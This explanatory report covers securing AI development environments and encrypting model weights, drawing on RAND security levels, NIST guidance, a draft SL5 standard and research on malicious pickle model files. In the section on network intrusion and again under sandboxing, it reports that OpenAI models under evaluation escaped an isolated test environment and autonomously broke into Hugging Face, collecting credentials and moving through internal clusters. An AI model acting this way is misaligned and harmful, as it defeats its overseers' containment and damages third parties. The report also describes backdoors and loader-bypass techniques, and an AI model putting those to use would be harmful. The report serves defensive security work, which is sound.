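# Secure development environments and the encryption of trained AI models

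## What a trained model consists of and who might steal or alter it

A trained AI model is a collection of computer files, and anyone who can read those files can copy them, possibly within minutes, even though training the model may have cost a hundred million dollars. A secure development environment is the set of machines, accounts, networks and tools with which an organisation writes, trains, tests and packages a model, arranged to prevent outsiders from getting in and the model from being taken out. Encryption protects the finished files in storage, during transfer to other machines and, with special hardware, while the model runs. Most of these methods come from ordinary computer security. AI differs mainly in that a few files are worth so much and that alterations to them are so hard to detect.

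### The parts of the package

A model package contains everything needed to run a trained model. Most of its size and value is in the weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs come close to the desired ones. This report uses the example of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. Its weights take up one terabyte (TB), which fits on a drive smaller than a phone and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection in about 13 minutes.

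The architecture description sets out how the numbers fit together, specifying the count, kinds and order of the layers of computation. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* distinguishes the model code, which defines this structure, from the framework code, which consists of general libraries such as PyTorch and JAX that carry out the arithmetic. The tokenizer cuts text into short pieces and gives each a number, because the model computes only with numbers. A configuration file holds settings such as the longest text the model can accept.

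A thief who takes only the tokenizer or the configuration gains little, and some developers publish theirs. The big frameworks are free to download. A developer's own code for running the model is worth more, because it can contain techniques for running it faster and more cheaply, and an unpublished architecture can save a rival months of research. But a thief who has only these parts still has to train a model before it can answer questions.

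The lack of instructions for using the weights, which alone are a terabyte of numbers, provides little protection against a thief. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, pointed out that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The architecture is also harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise and many more people need to know it. The wrong tokenizer would turn the output to gibberish, but the right one is also a small file.

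A thief who steals the complete package avoids the whole cost of training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It also cited an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

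Weights may not always be the most valuable thing to steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, compares them with know-how, such as a better training method. A stolen weight file gives the thief a working model at once. Know-how can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, so some of it may matter more strategically than any single model, but only to a thief who already has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Know-how is also scattered across code, documents and conversations, while weights are discrete files that a company can lock up, which is a good practical reason to protect the weights first.

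### Theft and tampering

Stealing a model means copying it. The original stays in place, so the owner may never notice, and no one can recall the copy once it has spread. RAND reported in 2024 that this had already happened to at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably to two. It cited a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Suppose a criminal group steals the 1 TB model, which is good at finding flaws in software. When people use the model through the developer's service, it refuses to help attack a hospital, and the developer can close the account of anyone who keeps asking. Once the model runs on the criminals' servers, the developer can't cut off the group's access, and a short round of further training can remove the refusals.

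An attacker may alter a model instead of stealing it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors for use in wartime. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs for years, then insert a security hole whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Wartime backdoors would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, which is one reason Nevo doubts that companies will pay for enough protection on their own.

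An attacker can alter the code in the package as well as the weights. Google's primer explains that frameworks include operations that read files and send data over networks, because training across many machines requires them. An attacker who adds these operations to the model code can use them to send out passwords or training data, so tampering can be the first step of a theft. If the attacker puts a backdoor in a layer that the model depends on, removing it may require retraining the whole model.

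The size of the weights helps protect them against theft, because a terabyte transfer stands out on a well-monitored network. It doesn't protect them against tampering, because an attacker may need to change only a small share of the numbers, and nobody can spot the altered ones by reading through a trillion of them.

### What encryption does, and where it stops

Encryption uses a public method and a secret key to turn a file into what looks like random noise, and the same key turns it back. The key is a long random number, commonly 256 bits (32 bytes), and an attacker who tried to guess it would face a 78-digit number of possibilities. A company that encrypts its terabyte of weights therefore has to guard 32 bytes instead of the whole terabyte, but anyone who gets both the key and the encrypted file has the model.

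Encrypting a file does not by itself prevent changes to it. With some common methods, an attacker who flips one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted one, and so can damage a weight without reading it. Authenticated encryption, usually AES-GCM, detects such changes by adding a short check value computed from the key and the encrypted data. The decrypting software recomputes the value and rejects the file if the two differ.

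A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file of any size, without a key. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash of 32 bytes. Changing one of the model's trillion weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A hash is weak protection on its own, though, because an attacker who swaps the file can often swap the hash listed beside it.

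A digital signature ties the hash to whoever approved the file. The signer keeps a private key and gives out a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature for a given file, but anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. It does not hide the contents or prove their quality, so a model that already had a backdoor when the developer signed it will still have a valid signature.

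Encryption works well for data at rest (in storage) and data in transit (moving over a network), because data can be stored and sent without being decrypted. Data in use, which are in memory while a processor computes with them, are harder to protect. To produce an answer, the processor multiplies the model's weights by numbers derived from the question, and multiplying weights under ordinary encryption gives meaningless results. The server therefore first decrypts the weights into memory, where anyone who controls its operating system can normally read them. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it requires enormously more computation. The usual remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory and processor that the hardware closes off even from the machine's operator.

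### How attackers get in

RAND listed 38 methods of attack on model weights, from cracking passwords to the military takeover of a building. The easiest ones exploit carelessness. For example, an attacker who finds valid credentials (the passwords, tokens and keys that people and programs use to log in) in a public code repository can simply log in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists in AI and security which attacks were feasible for which attackers. The specialists rated using exposed credentials and attacking through software suppliers as feasible even for amateurs.

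Attackers can get in through suppliers because hardly any developers write all the code that a model needs. A developer who installs a framework or a small open-source tool runs other people's code on machines that may hold the weights, and anyone who corrupts that code before it is distributed gains access to those machines. The specialists judge that corrupting hardware on its way to the customer is much harder for small attackers, because it takes physical access or access to the manufacturing process.

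Network intrusion usually begins with a flaw in software that the attacker can reach from outside. In July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face this way. The company hosts models and datasets for much of the AI field. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker supplied a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system to run code on one of its machines. The attacker then gained control of the underlying server, collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. It also found that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole operation. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) later reported that the agent was a model OpenAI was testing, and that it had acted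 on its own.

Insiders can skip all of this. A US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the conviction in August 2026. The judge cleared him of espionage but upheld the theft conviction, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description should worry defenders, because the theft still succeeded.

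Attacks that require physical access often involve an insider. RAND mentioned a USB cable, on sale for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to record conversations in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television for about two days before staff found it. The charge is an allegation and concerns conversations rather than model weights, but someone did get an unauthorised device into a room used for some of the company's most confidential meetings.

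RAND stressed that strong protection against one route of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A company can encrypt its main copy of the weights flawlessly and still have the model stolen through a forgotten copy on a test server.

### RAND's five security levels

A developer has to choose which attackers to plan for, because no organisation can defend equally against an amateur and a foreign intelligence service. Much of the field now makes that choice using a scale from the 2024 RAND report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts in security and AI to define five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It matches each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5), which sets minimum measures in addition to those of the levels below it.

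| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Scale of one operation | Some of what it adds for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Best-effort encryption, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keys in a key management system (a service that holds keys and controls their use), encrypted transfers |
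| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, TEEs |
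| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for all weights not in production use |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND ranked them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that reports SL2 security has therefore promised very little about protection against its own staff. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet build an SL5 system.

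The scale is based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered the lists as a rough guide, not a certification standard. It considered only theft, so a high level does not directly measure protection against tampering.

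AI agents make the definitions even harder to apply. RAND measured attackers by staff, time and money, but the intruder at Hugging Face was software that took many thousands of actions without a team of hackers behind it. Nevo, also the 2024 report's lead author, expects AI to strengthen poorly resourced attackers in particular. If so, an operation with an OC2 budget may become as capable as one at OC3 or above, and a developer who chose a security level based on the attacker's likely budget will have chosen one that is too low.

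Developers and policy writers have nonetheless adopted the scale. In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) attached recommended security levels to the capability thresholds in its safety framework, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Nevo objected that the plan called for only SL2 on models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026, partly meets this objection by raising the security level for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. RAND designed SL3 for largely the same attackers, though the company did not adopt that level by name.

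RAND has since extended the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and added a parallel series, ISL1 to ISL5, for know-how, so a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its methods. Nevo wants the US government to make SL5 achievable within a few years and to extend the protection to cover malicious modification and sabotage. The proposal includes government-owned data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. A draft SL5 standard begins to specify what the top level requires of a developer's network.

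## Setting up the development environment and limiting what can leave it

Few developers need a network built to the SL5 draft, but anyone with a valuable model can take the ordinary steps that come before it. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) sets out most of these steps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it as SP 800-218A. It extends NIST's general framework for writing secure software to AI and divides the work into numbered tasks. Tasks labelled PO prepare the organisation, and those labelled PS protect the software.

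Three tasks that Booth and colleagues added for AI matter most for the model files. PO.5.3 covers continuously monitoring development systems, PS.1.2 covers protecting training data, and PS.1.3 covers protecting weights. All three have high priority. The document is voluntary, and under each task it separates recommendations, which an organisation should follow, from considerations, which it should only think about.

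### Finding every copy

A company can't restrict access to a model copy it has forgotten, so the work starts with an inventory. During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights so far, so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. A run that saves the 1 TB example model every six hours for two months leaves about 240 checkpoints, and any of the last few would be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Then the evaluation team takes a copy, someone makes a compressed version for cheaper hardware, and another team fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) for customer service.

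The inventory should list each copy's location, hash, deletion date, the person responsible for it and the accounts that can read it. Deleting old checkpoints is probably the security measure that takes the least effort, because deleted files no longer need protection.

Booth and colleagues mention inventories only in a note to task PS.3.1, a low-priority task on archiving finished releases. An inventory of weights made at that stage comes too late, because most of the copies exist before any release. Their more useful advice, under PS.3.2, is to track a model's derivatives, such as fine-tuned versions, and record which models learned from sensitive data such as medical records. The company can then decide whether to restrict those models to people who are already allowed to see the records. Models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, so a fine-tuned copy can leak patients' details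 that the original model never contained.

### Separate zones

The next step is to divide the environment so that an intruder in one part doesn't automatically reach the rest. A workable division has four zones. Engineers write code in a zone with internet access and no weights. The training zone holds the weights, the data and the expensive chips, and has no route to the internet. Testers run checkpoints in an evaluation zone. The release zone holds only approved packages, and very few people can add to it. Code enters the training zone after a review, and checkpoints go from there to evaluation and release, but weights never move to the zone where engineers write code.

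RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, an online guide, recommends dividing up training environments this way because it limits the damage from any one compromised component. Booth and colleagues are more cautious. They give high priority to task PO.5.1, on separating and protecting environments, but list isolating running systems from each other only as a consideration, "to the extent feasible". Four zones are hard for a small team to maintain because each needs its own accounts, machines and network rules. A company of ten people might reasonably merge some zones, as long as the weights stay out of the coding zone.

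The training zone also needs some internal separation. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping weights apart from training data (PS.1.3) and storing reward models separately from both (PS.1.1). A reward model scores the main model's answers during training, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. Someone who can alter the reward model can therefore train the main model to behave badly without editing its weights directly.

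An attacker may also be able to plant a backdoor by adding the right documents to the training data. PS.1.2 therefore covers the data for testing and fine-tuning as well as for the main training run. Booth and colleagues recommend monitoring all of it for changes and suggest keeping a secure copy. Hashes recorded when the files arrive make later changes detectable. If a backdoor turns up a year after training, investigators can search the archived copy for its source.

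### Accounts and short-lived credentials

Every person and every program needs a separate account. If six engineers share an "admin" login, the log won't show which of them copied the weights. Each account should have only the permissions it needs, a rule known as least privilege. Booth and colleagues apply the rule to tools and services as well as people (PS.1.1), which matters because programs do most of the reading and writing in a training cluster. For example, a training job has to read the training data and write checkpoints, but not read other teams' models or delete logs. Companies usually attach permissions to roles, such as "evaluator", so that people who change roles lose their old permissions.

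Credentials should also expire quickly. A long-lived access key left in a code repository works until someone cancels it. With short-lived credentials, a program proves its identity to a central service when it starts and receives a credential that works for, say, one hour. If that credential is left in a repository, a thief can use it for at most an hour. Under PO.5.1, Booth and colleagues also recommend continuously searching every environment for passwords and keys stored as readable text.

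This doesn't help much against an intruder who still controls the machine, because they can request a new credential every hour. The damage then depends on what the account is allowed to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a reduction in "standing privileges", permissions that an account holds even when it isn't using them. The alternative is to grant a permission for one job and withdraw it when the job ends.

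### Keeping weights off laptops

Laptops can be lost, taken abroad or used to open email attachments from strangers. Task PO.5.2 in NIST's general framework covers hardening developers' computers, and Booth and colleagues added nothing specific to AI there. Their recommendation under PS.1.1 to allow only indirect access matters more for weights. A researcher sends a question or a job to a service that holds the weights and gets back the output, while the file stays where it is. Booth and colleagues also suggest that organisations consider preventing all human access to weights and requiring all model development to happen in approved environments.

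The researcher's laptop serves only as a screen and keyboard for a machine in the training zone, with downloads and copy-and-paste switched off. An insider can still photograph the screen, but at 2,000 bytes per photograph, copying the 1 TB model would take 500 million photographs. A description of a training method might fit in three photographs, so this arrangement protects weights far better than it protects know-how.

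### Two people for each copy

Some staff will still have to move the actual files, for instance to set up a new data centre. Booth and colleagues list multi-party authorization among the additional protections for weights under PS.1.3. This means that no one can move the files alone. One engineer asks to copy a particular checkpoint to a particular place. A second person checks and approves the request, and the system then issues a credential that works only for that copy.

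*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires two-person approval for sensitive operations on the most important models and the keys that protect them. If the operation involves weights, at least one of the two must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The standard suggests enforcing two-person approval with cryptography, by splitting a secret so that neither person ever holds all of it. The underlying NIST control also advises organisations to consider rotating the pairs, which makes it harder for two people to plan a theft together.

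Two-person approval can fail unnoticed when it is required too often, because someone who gets fifty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. It makes sense to reserve it for copying weights, exporting them and changing who has access, and to let routine training jobs run under permissions that two people approved once. Changes to the approval system also need two people, because otherwise a single administrator could switch it off.

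### Logs that someone reads

The log should cover every read of a weight file, every change of permissions and every transfer between zones. It should go to a separate system that the administrators of the training zone can't edit, because an intruder with their passwords could otherwise erase the evidence. Under PO.5.3, Booth and colleagues recommend continuous security monitoring of every component that hosts a model or related resources, including weights, training data and the interfaces people use to access the model. They also recommend automatic alerts when activity passes a risk threshold. An alert should go out if an evaluation job that normally loads the 1 TB once reads it three times, or if a large transfer goes to a storage location that isn't in the inventory.

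Monitoring can reveal tampering as well as theft. Booth and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the model registry, the catalogue from which other systems fetch models. RAND recommends watching the training loss, a running measure of the model's errors, because unusual jumps may indicate poisoned data. A small, careful change to the data might not change the loss, so a loss that looks normal is weak evidence that nobody has interfered.

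An alert is useful only if someone can act on it. The attacker at Hugging Face moved between clusters over a weekend, when a warning in an unread inbox would not have helped. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint advice from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, recommends building, before an incident, ways to block or shut down an AI agent quickly.

### Running code that nobody has checked

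All of these steps assume that the programs inside a zone do roughly what their authors intended. But developers also have to run code they have no reason to trust, including free software from the internet and, increasingly, code that a model has just written. Booth and colleagues did not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, because they assumed that developers should evaluate all code before using it. That was reasonable in 2024, but it doesn't work when a model writes, runs and revises an experiment hundreds of times a day, because no one can review code that fast.

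The alternative is to run the code in a sandbox, an enclosure where even malicious code can do little harm. Sandboxes differ mainly in how they protect the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. According to the technology news site The Stack, code that runs as an ordinary process is fast but deals directly with the kernel. A capable program can therefore exploit a flaw in the kernel to gain more power over the machine. A container hides other processes, files and networks from the code, limits its use of processor time and memory, and can block selected requests to the kernel. But all containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in it can expose the whole machine.

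Stronger sandboxes put another layer between the code and the host's kernel. The open-source tool gVisor handles most of the code's requests in a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine still has to break through the software that divides the physical machine. The strongest option is a separate physical computer that holds nothing of value. More isolation generally means slower code or more hardware, which becomes significant for a company that runs millions of short experiments.

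The sandbox also needs a restricted network. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend allowing traffic only to a short list of approved destinations, called an allowlist, and routing it through a monitored gateway. They also recommend limiting communication between agents and using single-use machines where possible, so that nothing one agent leaves behind reaches the next. They ask developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. They advise telling agents clearly what is off limits, but designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

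That expectation is well founded. Fortune (2026) reported that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened after OpenAI models under evaluation got out of an isolated test environment. In August OpenAI announced that it now required stronger sandboxes for workloads that run model-written or otherwise untrusted code, and for software that could be compromised while it processes a model's output. Such software would presumably include a program that opens and grades the files a model produces, which is easy to overlook because it is the company's own code and looks trustworthy.

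OpenAI also added controls to isolate riskier workloads from the internet. It designed them so that taking over one workload or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or another internal network, and an attacker would have to succeed at least twice. The principle is sound, but two barriers built from the same software may share a flaw, and an attacker who found it could get past both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, a later model with much stronger hacking abilities, again lists stricter isolation among the protections for internal development.

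### The missing NIST overlays

SP 800-218A describes what developers should protect but leaves most of the details to them. NIST plans to supply more of these details through control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to particular uses. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an overlay for AI developers that would match controls in the catalogue to the files and practices in SP 800-218A. A company that already follows the catalogue could then see which of its existing controls protect its weights and which controls it still lacks.

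That overlay doesn't exist yet. NIST had aimed to publish a first draft of an overlay for another use early in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September 2026. As of 20 October 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. The outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), concerns predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications. NIST has since renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS because a presidential order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Developers shouldn't wait for the overlays, which will be voluntary anyway.

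### The draft SL5 standard

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, a partial overlay for the most dangerous models. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and builds on existing government standards for the rest. They thank security executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, which doesn't mean that either company has adopted the draft.

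The draft standard requires all development, training and internal use of these models to take place on an air-gapped network, with no connection to any outside network. The network can span several sites over encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Every computer on the network, including the ones researchers type on, is in a specially built secure area with interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff may enter unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

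Within this network, Weight Enclaves hold the systems that work directly with the weights. These systems train, run and fine-tune the models and support interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. Each enclave occupies a single site. Everything else stays outside, including less risky models and the experiments that AI models design and run. Those experiments run on confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges, so researchers can still try out unreviewed code quickly without running it next to the weights.

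An enclave runs only code that has passed testing and carries a digital signature. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there, so nobody can type a command and run it immediately. They also want the AI chips themselves to refuse unsigned code. An attacker may still be able to combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. To prevent this, the chip could check the order of operations, or the company could approve only larger blocks of code that it has verified as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether either approach is feasible for real workloads.

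Before new training data enters the network, it goes to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for poisoned documents and other attacks on the model, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". The draft standard therefore protects considerably better against theft than against tampering through data.

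### How an outbound cap works

The draft standard's most distinctive measure is a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. An intruder with administrator rights can change a software setting, but can't make a slow physical link carry more than it was built for. The limit relies on the model being too large to copy out quickly, so it works even if every alarm fails.

The time needed to copy a file out is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. The 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits, which takes 800 seconds to copy over a 10 Gbit/s link. At 1 Mbit/s, the same copy takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The thief would have to use the link's full capacity throughout, and staff would probably notice that other traffic wasn't getting through.

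A thief can steal the model faster by compressing it first. Storing each weight in two bits instead of eight loses some quality, but it cuts the copy to a quarter of its size and the theft to about 23 days. A developer should therefore base the cap on the size of the smallest version worth stealing. The table shows what different caps achieve, counting each token of ordinary output as four bytes.

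| Outbound limit | Tokens per second it lets out | Time to copy 1 TB | Time at a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | about 310 million | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 32 Mbit/s | 1 million | 2.9 days | 17 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | about 31,000 | 93 days | 23 days |
| 0.25 Mbit/s | about 7,800 | about a year | 93 days |

Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the cap, leaving it to depend on the model's size and the expected attacker. The number of enclaves holding the same model also matters, because a thief with access to two of them can send half the model through each and finish in half the time.

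### Where the cap fails

The cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A popular public service does not meet this condition. If it sends out one million tokens a second at four bytes each, its ordinary output is about 346 gigabytes of text a day, roughly a third of the size of the model. The service needs a 32 Mbit/s link to send that text, and the same link could carry the entire model out in under three days.

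A thief who took over the whole link would cut off every customer and probably get caught. Hiding the stolen data in 1% of the traffic would be much safer for the thief but would take about 289 days, or 72 days for the compressed copy. So a cap still helps at this speed, but the developer now relies on monitoring to find the 1%, and the cap was meant to work when monitoring fails.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of data that has to leave the enclave. Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and the enclave can delete it and send only the answer. If nine out of ten tokens are reasoning, the service needs 3.2 Mbit/s instead of 32, and stealing the full model at that rate would take 29 days. For internal research, a powerful model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside the enclave would carry out. If the output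 is still too large relative to the model, the draft standard requires other controls.

Training spread over several sites has the same problem. The sites work on different parts of the data and regularly exchange gradients, the changes each site has calculated for the weights. A gradient contains one number per weight, so for the example model, at one byte per number, it is also 1 TB. Sending even one gradient a day takes a steady 93 Mbit/s, so any speed limit that allows this would also allow a stolen copy of the model to leave every day.

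The draft standard therefore prohibits direct network connections between enclaves and requires staff to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. Moving a terabyte that way is easy, but training across sites usually needs exchanges far more often than a courier can make them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a method that exchanges gradients once a day on physical drives, but call it speculative. They leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If nobody can, they write, the rule on physical drives could make training across distant sites impractical or impossible. This could seriously handicap a company that can't find enough electricity for all its chips in one place.

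### What isolation costs researchers

Strict isolation slows researchers down. A researcher trying to understand why a model fails normally types a few lines, looks at the result and types a few more. In a Weight Enclave, each change must be tested and signed before it runs. If that takes half an hour, someone who used to try forty variations in a working day can try about sixteen. The researcher also has to travel to a secure area. Interpretability researchers would be slowed more than most because they need direct access to the weights, and much of their work is meant to make models safer.

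OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much these limits can burden a company. After the July incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its expanded monitoring of models takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Business Standard (2026) reported that the company's largest training run did not restart until 28 August, when some smaller experiments were still on hold.

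Those weeks are a reasonable objection to strict isolation. A company that accepts such delays may lose ground to less careful rivals, and it may end up no safer if frustrated researchers start keeping unofficial copies of the weights. But much of OpenAI's delay came from rebuilding systems already in use. Designing the isolation in from the beginning would have caused less delay, which is also Thiergart and colleagues' main argument for starting early. Companies can't add secure buildings or new chip features at short notice when a model turns out to be dangerous.

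The case for the full SL5 design is strongest for models that a company uses mainly for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft standard for such a company, one close to fully automating AI research. Its best model would be extremely valuable to a rival state, and would be useful to the company even if only plans and results left the enclave, so a tight cap on outgoing data would restrict its work relatively little. For a model that answers millions of customers, the cap gives much weaker protection and an air gap is impossible, since customers have to reach the model from outside. For most developers, an inventory, separate zones, indirect access and two-person approval are a better use of the first months of effort. These measures need no new buildings, and they protect against the use of forgotten copies and stolen passwords, which an attacker would try first.

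## Checking incoming software and signing the finished model

Every development environment has to let in some files from outside. Suppose the team training the 1 TB model downloads a small open model from Hugging Face to filter spam out of its training data, along with the software library that runs the filter. Both will run in the training zone, close to the weights, so the team has to check them first. Months later, the team has to sign its own finished model so that everyone who loads it can check that nobody has changed it.

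### Model files that run code

Merely opening the spam filter could infect the machine. Many models come in pickle, the format that the programming language Python uses to save objects. A pickle file contains a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the object. Most create simple things such as numbers and lists. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some instructions fetch almost any Python function by name, and others call that function with inputs from the file.

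Libraries use this feature legitimately, for example to put weights back into the right structure, but an attacker can use it to call the function that runs operating-system commands. The command runs while the model is loading, with all the permissions of the account that loads it. Security researchers have warned about this publicly since 2011.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a short header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. The loading software only copies the numbers into memory, so the file contains no code to run.

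Safetensors protects only the weight file, though. The code that defines the architecture comes separately, and some models on Hugging Face need their own Python code to run. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) also cites research on malicious configuration files, which can trigger code during loading without changing the weights. A safetensors file can also contain backdoored weights.

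Formats other than pickle are risky too. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, saves a model as a network of operations, and an attacker can misuse some legitimate operations to read files or run code. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) found that the scanners on model hubs missed some of these cases. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks of this kind in 2025, whereas almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle.

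In March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The two figures can't be compared directly because the first includes older repositories, but publishers do seem to be moving to safer formats for new models. The old files remain in use, and publishers who convert a model often leave the pickle copy next to the new one.

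The team should use the safetensors version of the spam filter if there is one. In this example there isn't, as was the case for about a fifth of popular repositories in March 2025.

### What loaders and scanners catch

PyTorch, the most widely used framework, has a restricted loader that lets a pickle file call only functions on a short approved list. It has been the default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model this loader would reject. Some libraries switch the loader off so that their models still load, and the user may never notice.

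Their own tool, PickleBall, works out a separate approved list for each library by analysing its source code. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test but also refused a fifth of the 252 harmless ones, which is a lot for users to put up with. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (*ShadowPickle*, July 2026) got malicious files past PyTorch's restricted loader and many leading scanners.

A scanner reads the file without running it and looks for suspicious functions. The trouble is that harmless models use some of the same functions as malicious ones. Qin and colleagues ran three common scanners on about 700 harmless files:

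- PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged a quarter of them.
- Fickling flagged 99.6%, because its list of approved functions is so short.
- ModelScan raised few false alarms but failed to scan about 30% of the test files.

Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the new, popular pickle files "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a general-purpose Python function for ordinary reasons.

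Two newer tools look at what a file does with a function. Qin and colleagues built one of them, DITTO, which steps through the file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then gives the relevant steps to a language model to judge. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. That's a big improvement, although they assembled the test set themselves, and attackers can now write files meant to fool the language model.

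Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, take the other approach. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs the model and records every request it makes to the operating system, such as opening a network connection. Half of the scans finish within 12.3 seconds. ModelShield can't detect an attack that does nothing during the test, for instance because the code waits for a certain date.

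### How common malicious models are

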